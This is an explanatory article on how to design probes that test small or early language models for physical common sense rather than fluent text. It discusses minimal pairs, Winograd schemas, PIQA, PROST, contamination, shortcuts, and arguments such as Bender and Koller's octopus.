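# Questions that test a young AI system for physical common sense rather than verbal fluency

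## What a physical common sense probe has to tell apart

Physical common sense is the everyday ability to tell what objects and materials will do, what causes what, and what an action requires. People use it when they carry a full cup slowly or open a box before putting something in. *From Heuristic to Analytic* (2023) describes it as people's intuitive rules and concepts for how the world physically works, and adds that people rarely talk about it.

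Artificial intelligence has had trouble with physical common sense for decades. *Commonsense-Based Interfaces* (Minsky, 2000) listed things any child knows about string: it can pull an object but not push it, and it can go into a box only after someone has opened it. No computer of the time could match the child's knowledge. By 2019, language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text, were doing well on questions about news and encyclopedia articles, and researchers tested them on household matters. *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) asked questions such as whether to apply eyeshadow with a cotton swab or a toothpick. People got 95% of these questions right, and the large models of that year got about 77%.

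A probe is a question, or a small set of linked questions, that tests whether a system has one particular ability. Building one for physical common sense is hard because a program can write well about swabs and string, and often answer correctly, without working out what would happen to them.

### Why likely sentences come easily

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws a word from this distribution, adds it to the text, and computes a new distribution for the word after that. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, its parameters,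 so that the words that really came next in the training text get higher probabilities. The probability of a whole sentence is then the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1})$$

Next-word prediction does not check a sentence against the world. A sentence about a sledge gliding over snow comes out well formed because the words "sledge", "snow" and "gliding" often appear together in text. The model may also have learned something about sledges, since some next words are hard to predict without knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin's examples include the word that follows "The square root of 4 is". But a fluent sentence alone is poor evidence of whether the model has such knowledge.

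Verbal fluency is the ability to produce likely, well-formed text on a subject, whether or not the system has worked out the content. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* between formal competence, getting the form of a language right, and functional competence, using language to get things done in the world. They warn against inferring good thinking from good language, a habit that works well enough when people judge each other. They also warn against assuming that a system that thinks badly must be bad at language.

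The gap between verbal fluency and physical common sense is easiest to see in early systems, meaning small models, models that have learned from little data, snapshots that researchers save during training, and prototypes. BabyLMs, a much-studied kind, learn from 100 million words. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares that amount with what a 13-year-old may have encountered, and with the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3. One BabyLM that serves as a baseline for others picks the grammatical sentence out of a pair 72% of the time, but according to *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025), it stays near chance on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that a French model with 125 million parameters scored between 49.9% and 51.0% on 2,200 EWoK items, both on its own and after three different attempts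 to help it. These scores are all well within the range expected from random guessing.

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) tested a larger model, with 7 billion parameters, at ten points in its training. Their results suggest that the model learned to distinguish different kinds of phrases in a particular order. Ungrammatical phrases were the first to become less probable than the rest. The probability gap between impossible and merely improbable events appeared later than the other gaps they measured.

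### One question in two versions

This example does not come from a published test. Ann stands still on flat snow, holding one end of a rope. The other end is tied to a sledge. Can she use the rope to push the sledge away? In the paired version, she holds a rigid pole instead, and its far end is fixed to the sledge.

The answer is no for the rope and yes for the pole. In an interview that Web of Stories recorded in 2011, Minsky explained that a taut string cannot change its length, so a pulled object has to follow, whereas a pushed string just curls up. A pole cannot curl, so it passes the push on. The words "stands still" rule out Ann walking over and pushing the sledge by hand. Two versions of a question form a minimal pair if they differ in one small fact that reverses the right answer.

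A system that answers "no" about the rope may have worked the answer out, in which case its answer depends on the details in the question about Ann, the sledge and the thing between them. It may also have remembered the answer. Minsky's sentence about string has been in print since 2000, and "pushing on a string" is a stock phrase in English. Memory is enough for some questions, such as who wrote *The Origin of Species*, but it is a nuisance in a probe of reasoning. When the test questions or their answers are in the training data, researchers call this contamination.

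A shortcut is a feature of the question that lets a system predict the right answer without the ability under test. People tend to ask "Can she...?" when there is a catch, so a system could do quite well by answering "no" to every question of that form. A system can also be right by luck, since a random guess answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time.

| Where the answer comes from | Rope | Rigid pole |
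|---|---|---|
| Working it out | No (right) | Yes (right) |
| Remembering that string cannot push | No (right) | No (wrong), or a guess |
| Shortcut: "Can she...?" has a catch | No (right) | No (wrong) |
| Shortcut: "push" goes with "pole", "pull" with "rope" | No (right) | Yes (right) |
| Luck | Right half the time | Right half the time |

The pair exposes a system that always answers "no", and it reduces the chance of passing by guessing to one in four. A guesser would get all ten of ten such pairs right about once in a million tries. The pair doesn't catch the system in the fourth row, which has only learned which verbs go with which tools and still passes both versions. To catch it, a tester could keep the word "rope" but say that the rope froze stiff overnight, so that the word association still points to "no" while the correct answer becomes "yes".

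Word association of this sort is a real hazard. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models give to possible and impossible sentences. In the hardest pairs, the possible sentence ended in an unrelated word (a car "was given a parking ticket by the explorer") and the impossible one in a related word ("by the brake"). No model did better than chance on these pairs, and many did worse. In one family of models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy never rose above chance at any size or stage of training. The impossible sentences all put a lifeless thing in a role that needs a living one, so the result does not carry over directly to ropes.

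Hu and colleagues got a more encouraging result with physical events. They wrote 70 items, such as chilling a drink using ice, snow, fire or "yesterday", and found that models from 124 million to 70 billion parameters gave the probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical endings successively lower probabilities on average. A baseline that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text could not separate the first three, so the models had learned more than which words tend to follow each other. The two findings are compatible, because Michaelov and colleagues deliberately used items in which word association conflicted with possibility, and Hu and colleagues did not. A system can have learned a good deal about what is possible and still favor an impossible ending because it contains a related word.

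An early system may use different shortcuts at different points in its training. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) finds three phases in how language models learn to compare entities. Its controlled experiments show that the makeup of the training text determines which phases appear and when.

### Three ways to take the answer

In a forced choice, the system picks from given options, here "yes" or "no". Scoring is easy, and the tester knows what score to expect from guessing. Letting the system answer in its own words nearly rules out lucky guesses and may bring out a reason ("the rope would go slack"), but someone has to judge the text, and a fluent system can give a plausible reason for an answer it reached some other way.

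Probability scoring tests a model without having it write an answer. The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to candidate answers, such as "yes" and "no" directly after the question about Ann. The tester can also leave out the question and compare two whole sentences, one in which Ann pushes the sledge away with a pole and one in which she does it with a rope. This works even on a model that has never learned to answer questions, so it is the usual choice for early systems. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), for example, describes scoring models of 35 to 130 million parameters on grammatical minimal pairs after every 100 steps of training. The method needs access to the probabilities, which companies restrict for many newer models.

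*Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the format matters by testing the same models on the same items in several ways. One item paired "The nanny tutored the boy" with "The boy tutored the nanny". The base version of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability in 82% of such pairs. It scored 63% when asked to choose between sentence 1 and sentence 2. When asked whether each sentence was plausible, yes or no, it got both right in only 14% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. A version with extra training in following instructions scored 73%, 84% and 46% on the same three tests. Two other models stayed at chance however they were asked, although they gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability in 71% to 79% of the same pairs.

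Probability scoring has its own weakness, because everything about a sentence affects its probability. Long sentences and rare words lower it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, show that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth write about one moon. They advise comparing probabilities only within minimal pairs, where the effects of the rest of the sentence cancel out. Even minimal pairs can mislead. The French model mentioned above scored 34% on a translated language test, well below chance, because the correct sentence kept containing the rarer word. For the question about Ann, the safest method is to score "yes" and "no" after both versions and check whether "yes" becomes more probable when the rope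 becomes a pole.

### What people leave unwritten

How likely people are to say something is a distraction when testing grammar, but it is more central when testing physical common sense, because a model trained on text first learns what people write, and people write about what is worth mentioning. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme examined word counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions as motorcycle crashes, although in the United States in 2006 motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and planes about once every 80 million miles.

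Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. People rarely write what their readers can infer, such as that a person cannot grab what is out of reach or walk through a wall. Text does sometimes imply such facts indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", which makes sense only to someone who expects dropped glasses to break.

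A sentence can therefore be rare in text because the event never happens or because it is too ordinary to report. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that the bias mainly blurs the line between likely and unlikely events, while impossible events are nearly absent from text and so correctly get low scores. Results from Kauf and colleagues partly support this. Their basic models were right on 93% to 97% of pairs like the teacher buying the laptop and the laptop buying the teacher, but on only 71% to 82% of pairs that swap two people, such as a nanny and a boy, where the worse sentence is unlikely rather than impossible. However, the models also reached 91% to 93% on pairs like an actor winning an award or a battle, where the worse sentence is also only unlikely.

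More text helps with some of this. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colours of objects. Earlier work had found that smaller models exaggerated the bias in their training text, and the very large models of 2022 overcame part of it. Scale helps less with pictures. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, point out that people who caption a photograph of a boy throwing a ball don't mention that the ball will fall. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web-scale dataset, really describe where things are in relation to each other. More data and more parameters did not by default give the image-and-text models they tested the missing skills, but captions that annotators wrote to specific instructions did help. An early system that learns from text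 alone is worse placed than either kind of large model, because it has seen far fewer indirect clues about the physical world.

### Three questions in dispute

Researchers disagree about which questions show whether a system worked out an answer or got it another way. Some rely on a single well-made item, such as a Winograd schema, a sentence in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. Others want families of controlled variants, such as the same question about an ordinary rope and a frozen one. Some doubt that any question in words can show the difference.

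Readers also disagree about what a right answer shows. If a system correctly answers the questions about the rope, the pole and the frozen rope, one reader will conclude that it understands stiffness, while another will look for a subtler association that the tester missed.

A wrong answer is no easier to interpret. The system may lack the ability, or it may have been hindered by a task demand, which is a difficulty unrelated to the ability, such as following an answer format. It may also have the relevant fact but fail to use it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models everyday problems in which prominent but irrelevant numbers drew attention away from a physical prerequisite. The models often missed the prerequisite. In many of the failures that the researchers followed up, the same model produced the missing fact once they removed the original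 framing.

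## The view that a well-built question is enough

Some researchers blame the trouble on badly built questions. They think that if a system cannot dodge a question, look up the answer or rely on which words tend to appear together, then a right answer is good evidence that it knows the relevant fact about the world. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test based on this principle in 2010 in response to the Turing test.

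### Conversation leaves room to dodge

In 1950 Alan Turing suggested that people stop arguing about whether machines can think and instead test whether an interrogator, after a long typed conversation, can tell a machine from a person. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) accept Turing's emphasis on behavior but object to using conversation as the test. To pass, a machine has to pretend to be a person, inventing details such as its height and parents, and people are very forgiving about what counts as a reply. Levesque and his colleagues found puns, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts, but hardly any direct answers, in transcripts from the Loebner competition, a restricted Turing test in which judges had five minutes.

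The chatbot Eugene Goostman, which some people credited with passing the Turing test in 2014, shows the problem. In an exchange printed in Scientific American, an interviewer asks how many legs a camel has. The program replies that it is something between two and four, maybe three, adds a smiley and asks what the interviewer does for a living. It gives a millipede two legs, though "Chernobyl mutants may have them up to five", and repeats the camel answer for an ant. The replies are quite good small talk, but none gives a correct number of legs.

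A forced choice between two answers prevents a system from responding with small talk. But it allows guessing and shortcuts, so Levesque needed questions that would defeat both.

### The trophy and the suitcase

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word. Each contains a pronoun that could refer to either of two things, and the differing word, called the special word, determines which one it is. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis has councilmen refusing demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it. The best-known physical example is Levesque's: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The system has to say whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. In the second version, "big" becomes "small".

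In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," grammar allows "it" to mean either object, but their sizes settle which one is meant. The trophy is larger than the space inside the suitcase. Shrinking the trophy could solve the problem, while shrinking the suitcase would make it worse, so "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" refers to the suitcase, which would have to grow for the trophy to fit. People make these inferences without noticing.

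The two versions differ only in the special word, which changes the answer, so any rule that ignores that word, such as "pick the noun nearest the pronoun", gets exactly one version right. The tester picks one version of each schema at random, so such a rule scores 50% on average. Levesque and colleagues thought 50 questions would be enough to rule out guessing. A guesser would get 45 or more of them right about twice in a billion tries.

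Shortcuts that do use the special word need a different defense. Levesque and colleagues reject a schema in which a racecar zoomed by a school bus because "it" was going so fast (or so slow), since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They would replace the racecar with a delivery truck. They also reject a schema in which women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant (or carcinogenic), since pills are never pregnant and the answer is clear without the rest of the sentence. A good schema has to be "Google-proof", meaning that word counts from a large collection of text do not reveal the answer.

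Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) make the strong claim that anything that correctly answers a series of such questions is very probably thinking in the full sense. They prefer the weaker claim that it is doing something we would take as a sign of thinking in a person. In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque (2014) adds that AI researchers should study intelligent behavior itself and what it depends on, rather than good imitations of it produced by simple tricks. Winograd schemas were meant to make those tricks fail.

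### How the test fell

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. Six systems entered, and the best got 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote both that paper and the 2012 one. With language models, Kocijan and his colleagues reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and another team had reached 90.1% by November. People get roughly 92% to 96% in most studies.

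Memory played some part in these scores but does not fully explain them. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, scored 88.3% without special training, but *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that its training text contained some of the questions. However, as early as June 2019, a model scored 89% on a variant of the challenge that used unpublished schemas as test items.

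Some schemas were also less Google-proof than their writers had believed. Human checkers found that word associations gave away the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired or removed. The word "repaired" gives away the answer because people often talk about repairing roofs but rarely about repairing trees.

Elazar and colleagues looked for clues to the answers that people would miss. They took RoBERTa, a model with 355 million parameters, trained it further on similar questions, and then deleted parts of the test sentences. The trophy sentence became "doesn't fit into because it is too large", with trophy and suitcase still the answer choices. RoBERTa was right on 61% of fragments like this, and on 65% when the researchers kept only the end, "because it is too large". Nobody should beat 50% on such fragments by reasoning,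 because they leave nothing to reason about. RoBERTa solved both versions of the trophy question from the fragments, and the researchers suspect that this much-quoted example was in its training text.

They also changed the scoring, giving a point only when the model got both versions of a schema right:

$$\text{groupScore}(x) = \min_j f(x_j)$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is 1 if the answer to version $j$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. Guessing now scores 25%. RoBERTa's score on the complete sentences fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. With 136 pairs, this means it got both versions right in 108 pairs and only one right in the other 28. So whenever it made a mistake, it had given the same answer to both versions even though the special word had changed.

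A score of 79% is still far above 25%, so leaks of this kind explain only part of the success. Elazar and colleagues attribute more of it to the extra training. They tested models without it by replacing the pronoun with the correct noun ("because the trophy is too ...") and comparing the probabilities of "large" and "small". RoBERTa got 48% of the pairs right. On WinoGrande, a newer collection of such questions, none of their six models reached 21%. They conclude that the models had learned much of what they needed from thousands of practice questions, which is a poor way to acquire common sense. A practice question may teach a model that steel is hard without teaching it anything about styrofoam.

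Kocijan and colleagues accept that the challenge failed as a test of common sense, although it was natural for people and easy to score. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what "it" means, a machine would have to do so too. They think large models instead relied on patterns in enormous amounts of text. They also regret not asking for explanations, since models that chose the right noun often could not pick out the right reason for it. Part of their argument is that the systems of 2020 to 2022 handled everyday matters outside the test badly. That evidence is now dated, but the mistaken assumption is still a problem for any test that looks only at answers.

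### Thousands of questions from crowds

Good schemas are slow to write. Davis managed three an hour. One response was to pay many people to write questions, then have a program throw out the bad ones.

WinoGrande, from 2019, began with about 44,000 sentences from crowd workers, who were given topics from WikiHow articles so that they wouldn't repeat themselves. A program called AFLite then filtered these down to about 12,000. It took the numerical representations that a trained RoBERTa model computed for each question, fitted many simple classifiers to random subsets, and discarded questions that more than 75% of the classifiers got right. But the filter often removed only one sentence of a pair, and Kocijan and colleagues count 56% of the remaining questions as having no twin. These questions have lost the protection that the two versions gave, and they seem to be easier, since RoBERTa scored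 78.3% on WinoGrande's full development set but 71.5% on the questions that still had a twin.

The quality of the questions also suffered. In one surviving item, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables, or the tablecloths, "were square". By 2021 a model had scored 91%, and researchers later reworded the questions to see how much models had memorized.

PIQA, the set of household questions from 2019, replaced the pronoun with a goal and two possible solutions. For example, to find something you lost on the carpet, should you cover the end of the vacuum cleaner with a solid seal or a hair net? The hair net is right because it lets air through but stops the lost object. Bisk and colleagues showed workers projects from Instructables, a website of home-made things, because workers without prompts kept thinking of forks and hammers. For each question, the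 workers wrote a goal, a solution and a "trick", a similar solution that would fail. PIQA has more than 16,000 questions for training and about 5,000 for testing. In about 60% of them, the two solutions differ by only one or two words.

RoBERTa had the best of the first scores, at 77%. GPT, with 124 million parameters, got 69%, and BERT, with 340 million, got 67%, partly because the filter had used BERT to decide which questions to discard. RoBERTa's accuracy varied widely with the word that distinguished the two solutions. It was 90% when the word was "spoon" and 75% when it was "water", which has many more uses. When the solutions differed by "before" or "after", or "top" or "bottom", RoBERTa did little better than chance.

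### Swapping "most" for "least"

In *PROST*, Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues (2021) went back to controlling the wording themselves. They wrote 14 templates on ten concepts, such as mass, height, stacking and breaking, and filled them with familiar objects to get 18,736 questions. In one template, someone on a balcony drops four objects, such as a pillow, a pen, a coin and a glass, and the model has to say which is most likely to break. Guessing among the four options gives 25%. *PROST* provides no questions for training a model beforehand.

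Models trained only on general text averaged between 24% and 33% accuracy. Many of them were sensitive to the order of the objects. Across all the models, accuracy was 40% when the right object came last in the list and 9% when it came third.

The researchers then replaced "most" with "least", "easiest" with "hardest" and so on. Someone who understands the question should do about equally well on both versions, but the models' scores differed by 18 percentage points on average. The gap was widest for the smaller RoBERTa model on questions about breaking, at almost 90 points. Its average of 45% was the best of any model without extra training in answering questions, but it must have scored about 90% on one version and close to zero on the other.

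This can happen because the "most likely to break" questions have one fragile object among three sturdy ones, while the "least likely" questions have one sturdy object among three fragile ones. A model that always picks something fragile gets full marks on the first version and nothing on the second. The smaller RoBERTa had probably learned which objects are fragile, which is real knowledge about the world, without connecting that knowledge to the word "most" or "least" in the question. UnifiedQA, a model of about 3 billion parameters with extra training on other question sets, averaged 81% on breaking with a gap of only 13 points between the two versions, so it looks much more like a system that uses the whole question.

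When the researchers trained UnifiedQA further on PIQA, its PROST score went down. They suspect it had learned PIQA's format and style more than the physical ideas the two tests share.

### Where the scores stand now

Most of these results are out of date. LLM Reference, a website that tracks test results, lists 21 models on PIQA with scores from 69.8% to 96.0%. The leader in November 2026 was ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu that was given five worked examples, whereas RoBERTa had trained on 16,000. Its score is slightly above the human score, so PIQA can no longer separate the best models from people, though it still separates small models from each other.

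A successor, *Global PIQA* (2025), covers more than 100 languages. Over 350 researchers, rather than paid crowds, contributed questions or translations. One part has 103 questions with four options each, partly inspired by PROST, in 131 language varieties. Some closed commercial systems average over 90% on this part, and the best model tested with downloadable weights, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averages 82%. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had expected more text and more parameters to bring only marginal gains. Gains on questions of this kind have been large, though today's systems differ from those of 2021 in many ways besides size.

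The translations also show a limit of such scores. In Ekpeye, a language with few speakers online, the best model got 33% on the same questions. The physical facts are the same in any language, so the wrong answers there reflect the models' grasp of Ekpeye more than their physical common sense.

### When the options give the answer away

In a crowd-written test, a worker typically writes a good solution and then changes it into a bad one. These changes leave traces, which researchers call annotation artifacts. PIQA's workers added negations, changed numbers or swapped in a related object that would not do the job. A system trained on thousands of these examples could learn what the bad solutions look like and pick the other one without considering the goal.

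The standard check is an answer-only baseline, in which the tester shows the system the options without the question and sees whether it beats chance. Elazar and colleagues applied the same idea to pronoun questions by using sentence fragments. Bisk and colleagues instead ran AFLite and checked that right and wrong solutions had nearly the same lengths and largely the same vocabulary. But they compared their models only with random guessing and with always giving the more common answer, so their scores do not show how much of RoBERTa's 77% came from the solutions alone.

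A model that scores above chance when it sees only the answer choices didn't need the goal, but it may still have needed physical knowledge. In one PIQA item, the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the choices are blowing into a tin can and blowing into a trash bag. A person can choose correctly without knowing the goal, because nobody can inflate a tin can.

A tester can avoid the problem by making each option right for some goal. In the vacuum cleaner example, the hair net is right if the goal is to find a lost earring, and the solid seal is right if the goal is to check the hose for leaks, since any air that still gets in must be coming through a hole. A system that ignores the goal now gets exactly half the questions right, however odd one of the options sounds. Changing the goal changes the right answer, just as changing the special word does in Levesque's questions. EWoK, the test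 of basic world knowledge, crosses two contexts with two statements in much the same way.

### What a good question can still show

A defender of the view must now give up the hope that one kind of question could test common sense in general. The weaker claim of 2012 has held up better, at least for particular pieces of knowledge. If a system gets both versions of many new schemas right, has had no practice on similar questions, and does no better than chance when the tester hides the part that matters, then its answers depend on the same facts as the right answers. A critic who still attributes those answers to a trick should be able to explain the trick.

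The claim is easier to defend for an early system than for a large one. In 2012, it was hard to check whether a question was "Google-proof" because search counts changed from day to day and ignored context. The makers of a BabyLM can search its whole training text. They can check whether the trophy sentence is there, count how often "trophy" appears near "big", and be certain whether the model was trained on WinoGrande. Nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial model.

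Even then, correct answers are evidence only about the kinds of questions asked. Kocijan and colleagues note that the same facts about fitting apply to a trophy in a suitcase, a picture on a page and a quart of milk in a bottle, and that people also use them to pack a container or follow a film in which someone packs one. A model could be able to use these facts only to resolve pronouns. To claim that it knows about fitting, a tester would also have to ask about the picture and the milk, and in a form other than "What is too big?"

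## The view that answers in text cannot show physical understanding

Some researchers think that no test conducted in words can establish that a system grasps the physical world. A tester can vary her questions about the trophy, the picture and the milk, but the questions and the system's answers will still be words. A system trained only on text might learn how words go together without learning anything about the things they stand for.

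### The octopus on the telegraph cable

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument for this view in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see the islands, but he is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will reply to A. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A, pretending to be B.

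O can easily handle small talk about daily life because he only has to sound like B. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions, and asks how it worked for B and how to improve it. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he cannot build one. He may notice that the message resembles older ones about mangoes and nails, to which B often replied "Cool idea, great job!", and send that. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means, and she would discover the deception if she survived. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller typed in a similar plea.

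The argument rests on how Bender and Koller define form and meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is what a speaker wants to get across with it. To understand $e$ is to recover $i$. What speakers want to get across usually concerns things outside language, but the training text contains only the expressions, so the system is never given $i$. Bender and Koller compare this with a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub but never given any information about what a program does when it runs. That model would have no way to learn how to run a program.

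Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller accept this, but say that a learner able to use unit tests has had help from its developers. Ordinary text similarly pairs actions with outcomes, as in "I leaned on the ladder and it slid", and a system that reads enough such reports could learn which outcomes follow which actions.

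Bender and Koller also assume that without understanding meaning, O could handle new messages only by memorizing infinitely many replies. An octopus that had learned general rules would not need to memorize them. If he had read in enough messages that a longer arm throws farther, he could advise A to lengthen the arm of her catapult without ever having seen a catapult. Bender and Koller could fairly respond that he still wouldn't know what he was talking about. But his advice would be right, and a tester who saw only the messages would mark it correct.

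Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems trained only to predict text. They exclude systems that also learn from pictures or from tasks that label how pieces of text relate. Today's leading chat models take in images and have had extensive extra training, so the argument no longer applies to them directly. It does apply to a BabyLM trained only on text.

Bender and Koller also predict that a text-only system would fail a sufficiently sensitive conversation test. The philosopher John Searle made a stronger claim in 1980. In his Chinese room, a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rule books, so even perfect answers would not prove understanding. A text probe of physical common sense is pointless if Searle is right, but still useful if Bender and Koller are right, because a good enough probe would reveal the octopus's lack of understanding.

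### Pushing the table

In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the testable prediction that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. Everyone knows this, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explains it.

By the following year, GPT-4 was answering such questions correctly. That is evidence against the prediction, but two things weaken it. GPT-4 could also take in images, so it was not a clean test of learning from text alone. People had also quoted and discussed LeCun's example online, so a later model could have remembered the answer.

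LeCun was probably close to right that people seldom write down that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, since they tend to leave out what is obvious. But a system may still be able to infer it from what people do write. "He wheeled in the trolley and poured the tea" makes sense only if the teapot came in with the trolley. A tester could check for the inference with a new minimal pair. In one version, a mug stands on a table while someone slowly pushes the table a meter to the left, so the mug moves too. In the other, the mug hangs from the ceiling just above the table and stays where it is. A system that has only memorized LeCun's example will probably answer that both mugs move.

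### From definitions to drawings

The octopus argument predicts a gap between what a system can say about a thing and what it can do when the thing appears in another form. In *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this gap with PhysiCo, a test covering 52 concepts from high-school physics, such as gravity, buoyancy and inertia.

The first part of PhysiCo uses words. Models read the Wikipedia definition of a concept, with its name blanked out, and chose the concept from four options. They also wrote their own descriptions with examples. Human judges found no factual errors in the descriptions by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3, and accepted 92.6% of Mistral's.

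The second part uses small colored grids. Each question shows three pairs of before-and-after grids and asks which of four concepts they illustrate. For gravity, a shape like an apple might drop from a shape like a tree. Harder items show an object following a curved path, or illustrate how gravity weakens with distance. The researchers drew the core set themselves. For a second set, they chose puzzles that reminded them of a physical concept from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), an existing collection of abstract puzzles. Models received the grids as tables of numbers or as pictures.

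| | Definitions in words | Core grids (test set) | Grids from ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7B) | 81.0% | 26.0% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 88.5% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.3% | 24.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 | 95.0% | 28.2% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| o3-mini-high | – | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o, as pictures | – | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, as pictures | – | 43.2% | 36.8% |
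| o1, as pictures | – | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| People | – | 89.5% | 77.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

On the core grids, the best model scored 43 percentage points below people. GPT-3.5 did as well as GPT-4 on the definitions but no better than chance on the core grids, so its score on the definitions is very weak evidence of what else it could do with the concepts.

The models could mostly see what was in the grids, but they could not tell which concept the grids illustrated. Yu and colleagues checked in several ways whether the models were just bad at reading grids. On 60 pairs of grids, GPT-4o described the objects and what had changed with 86.7% accuracy. Training Mistral and Llama-3 on other grid problems made almost no difference. Showing GPT-4 nine worked examples of other concepts lowered its score on a development set from 41% to 33%.

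PhysiCo's grid questions test everyday physical common sense only indirectly. To solve one, a system has to work out what three drawings have in common and then treat a moving block of color as a symbol for a falling apple. Someone blind from birth might find such drawings hard and still know that a dropped apple falls. PhysiCo has no questions between the definition and the drawing, such as what happens to a cup that someone lets go of, so it cannot show whether a model that failed on the drawings would also have failed on those. The size of the gap is specific to the models tested, which date from early 2025 or before. The finding that a model can define a concept almost perfectly and be unable to use it in another form has aged better.

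### Collisions that break the rules

Another way to keep models from relying on memorized text is to test them on physics that nobody has written about. Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, made computer-generated videos in which simple objects collide and the usual laws do not always hold. In one scenario, a moving object hits a resting object of equal mass and continues at the same speed, when it should have slowed down. In another, red objects pass through other objects and the rest behave normally. The researchers showed each model three example videos from a scenario and the first frame of a new one, then asked it to choose from four options what would happen. They tested 13 open models that accept both text and images and have roughly 1 to 25 billion parameters.

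Even with normal physics and no examples, the models scored above 80% in only 6 of 39 combinations of model and scenario. Some models correctly stated that an elastic collision conserves kinetic energy but then got the collision wrong.

When given examples, the larger models seemed to learn the strange laws quite well. Qwen2-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters, scored 94.6% in the scenario where the moving object does not slow down. But each example included a question and its correct answer in words. When Sreekumar and Boddeti removed the questions and answers and left only the videos, Qwen2-VL scored 3.75%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model was consistently choosing wrong answers, most likely the ones that would be correct under real physics.

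They also tried the reverse, keeping the words and replacing the videos with frames from unrelated ones. In 87% of combinations, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The models had been getting the answer from the worded examples and had hardly needed the videos. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* reports a similar result for traffic scenes, with 12 models often giving plausible answers when the images were degraded or missing.

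Ten people who saw only the videos scored above 90% in many of the InPhyRe scenarios, though they found the rules about red objects harder. Each person answered one question per scenario, so each percentage rests on ten answers. The comparison was also a little unfair to the models, because the researchers put a randomly chosen letter after each example video to get single-letter replies, and the models may have taken these letters for real answers. Sreekumar and Boddeti also found that they could identify the scenario from the internal states of their smallest model, so at least in that model, some of the difficulty was in using the information.

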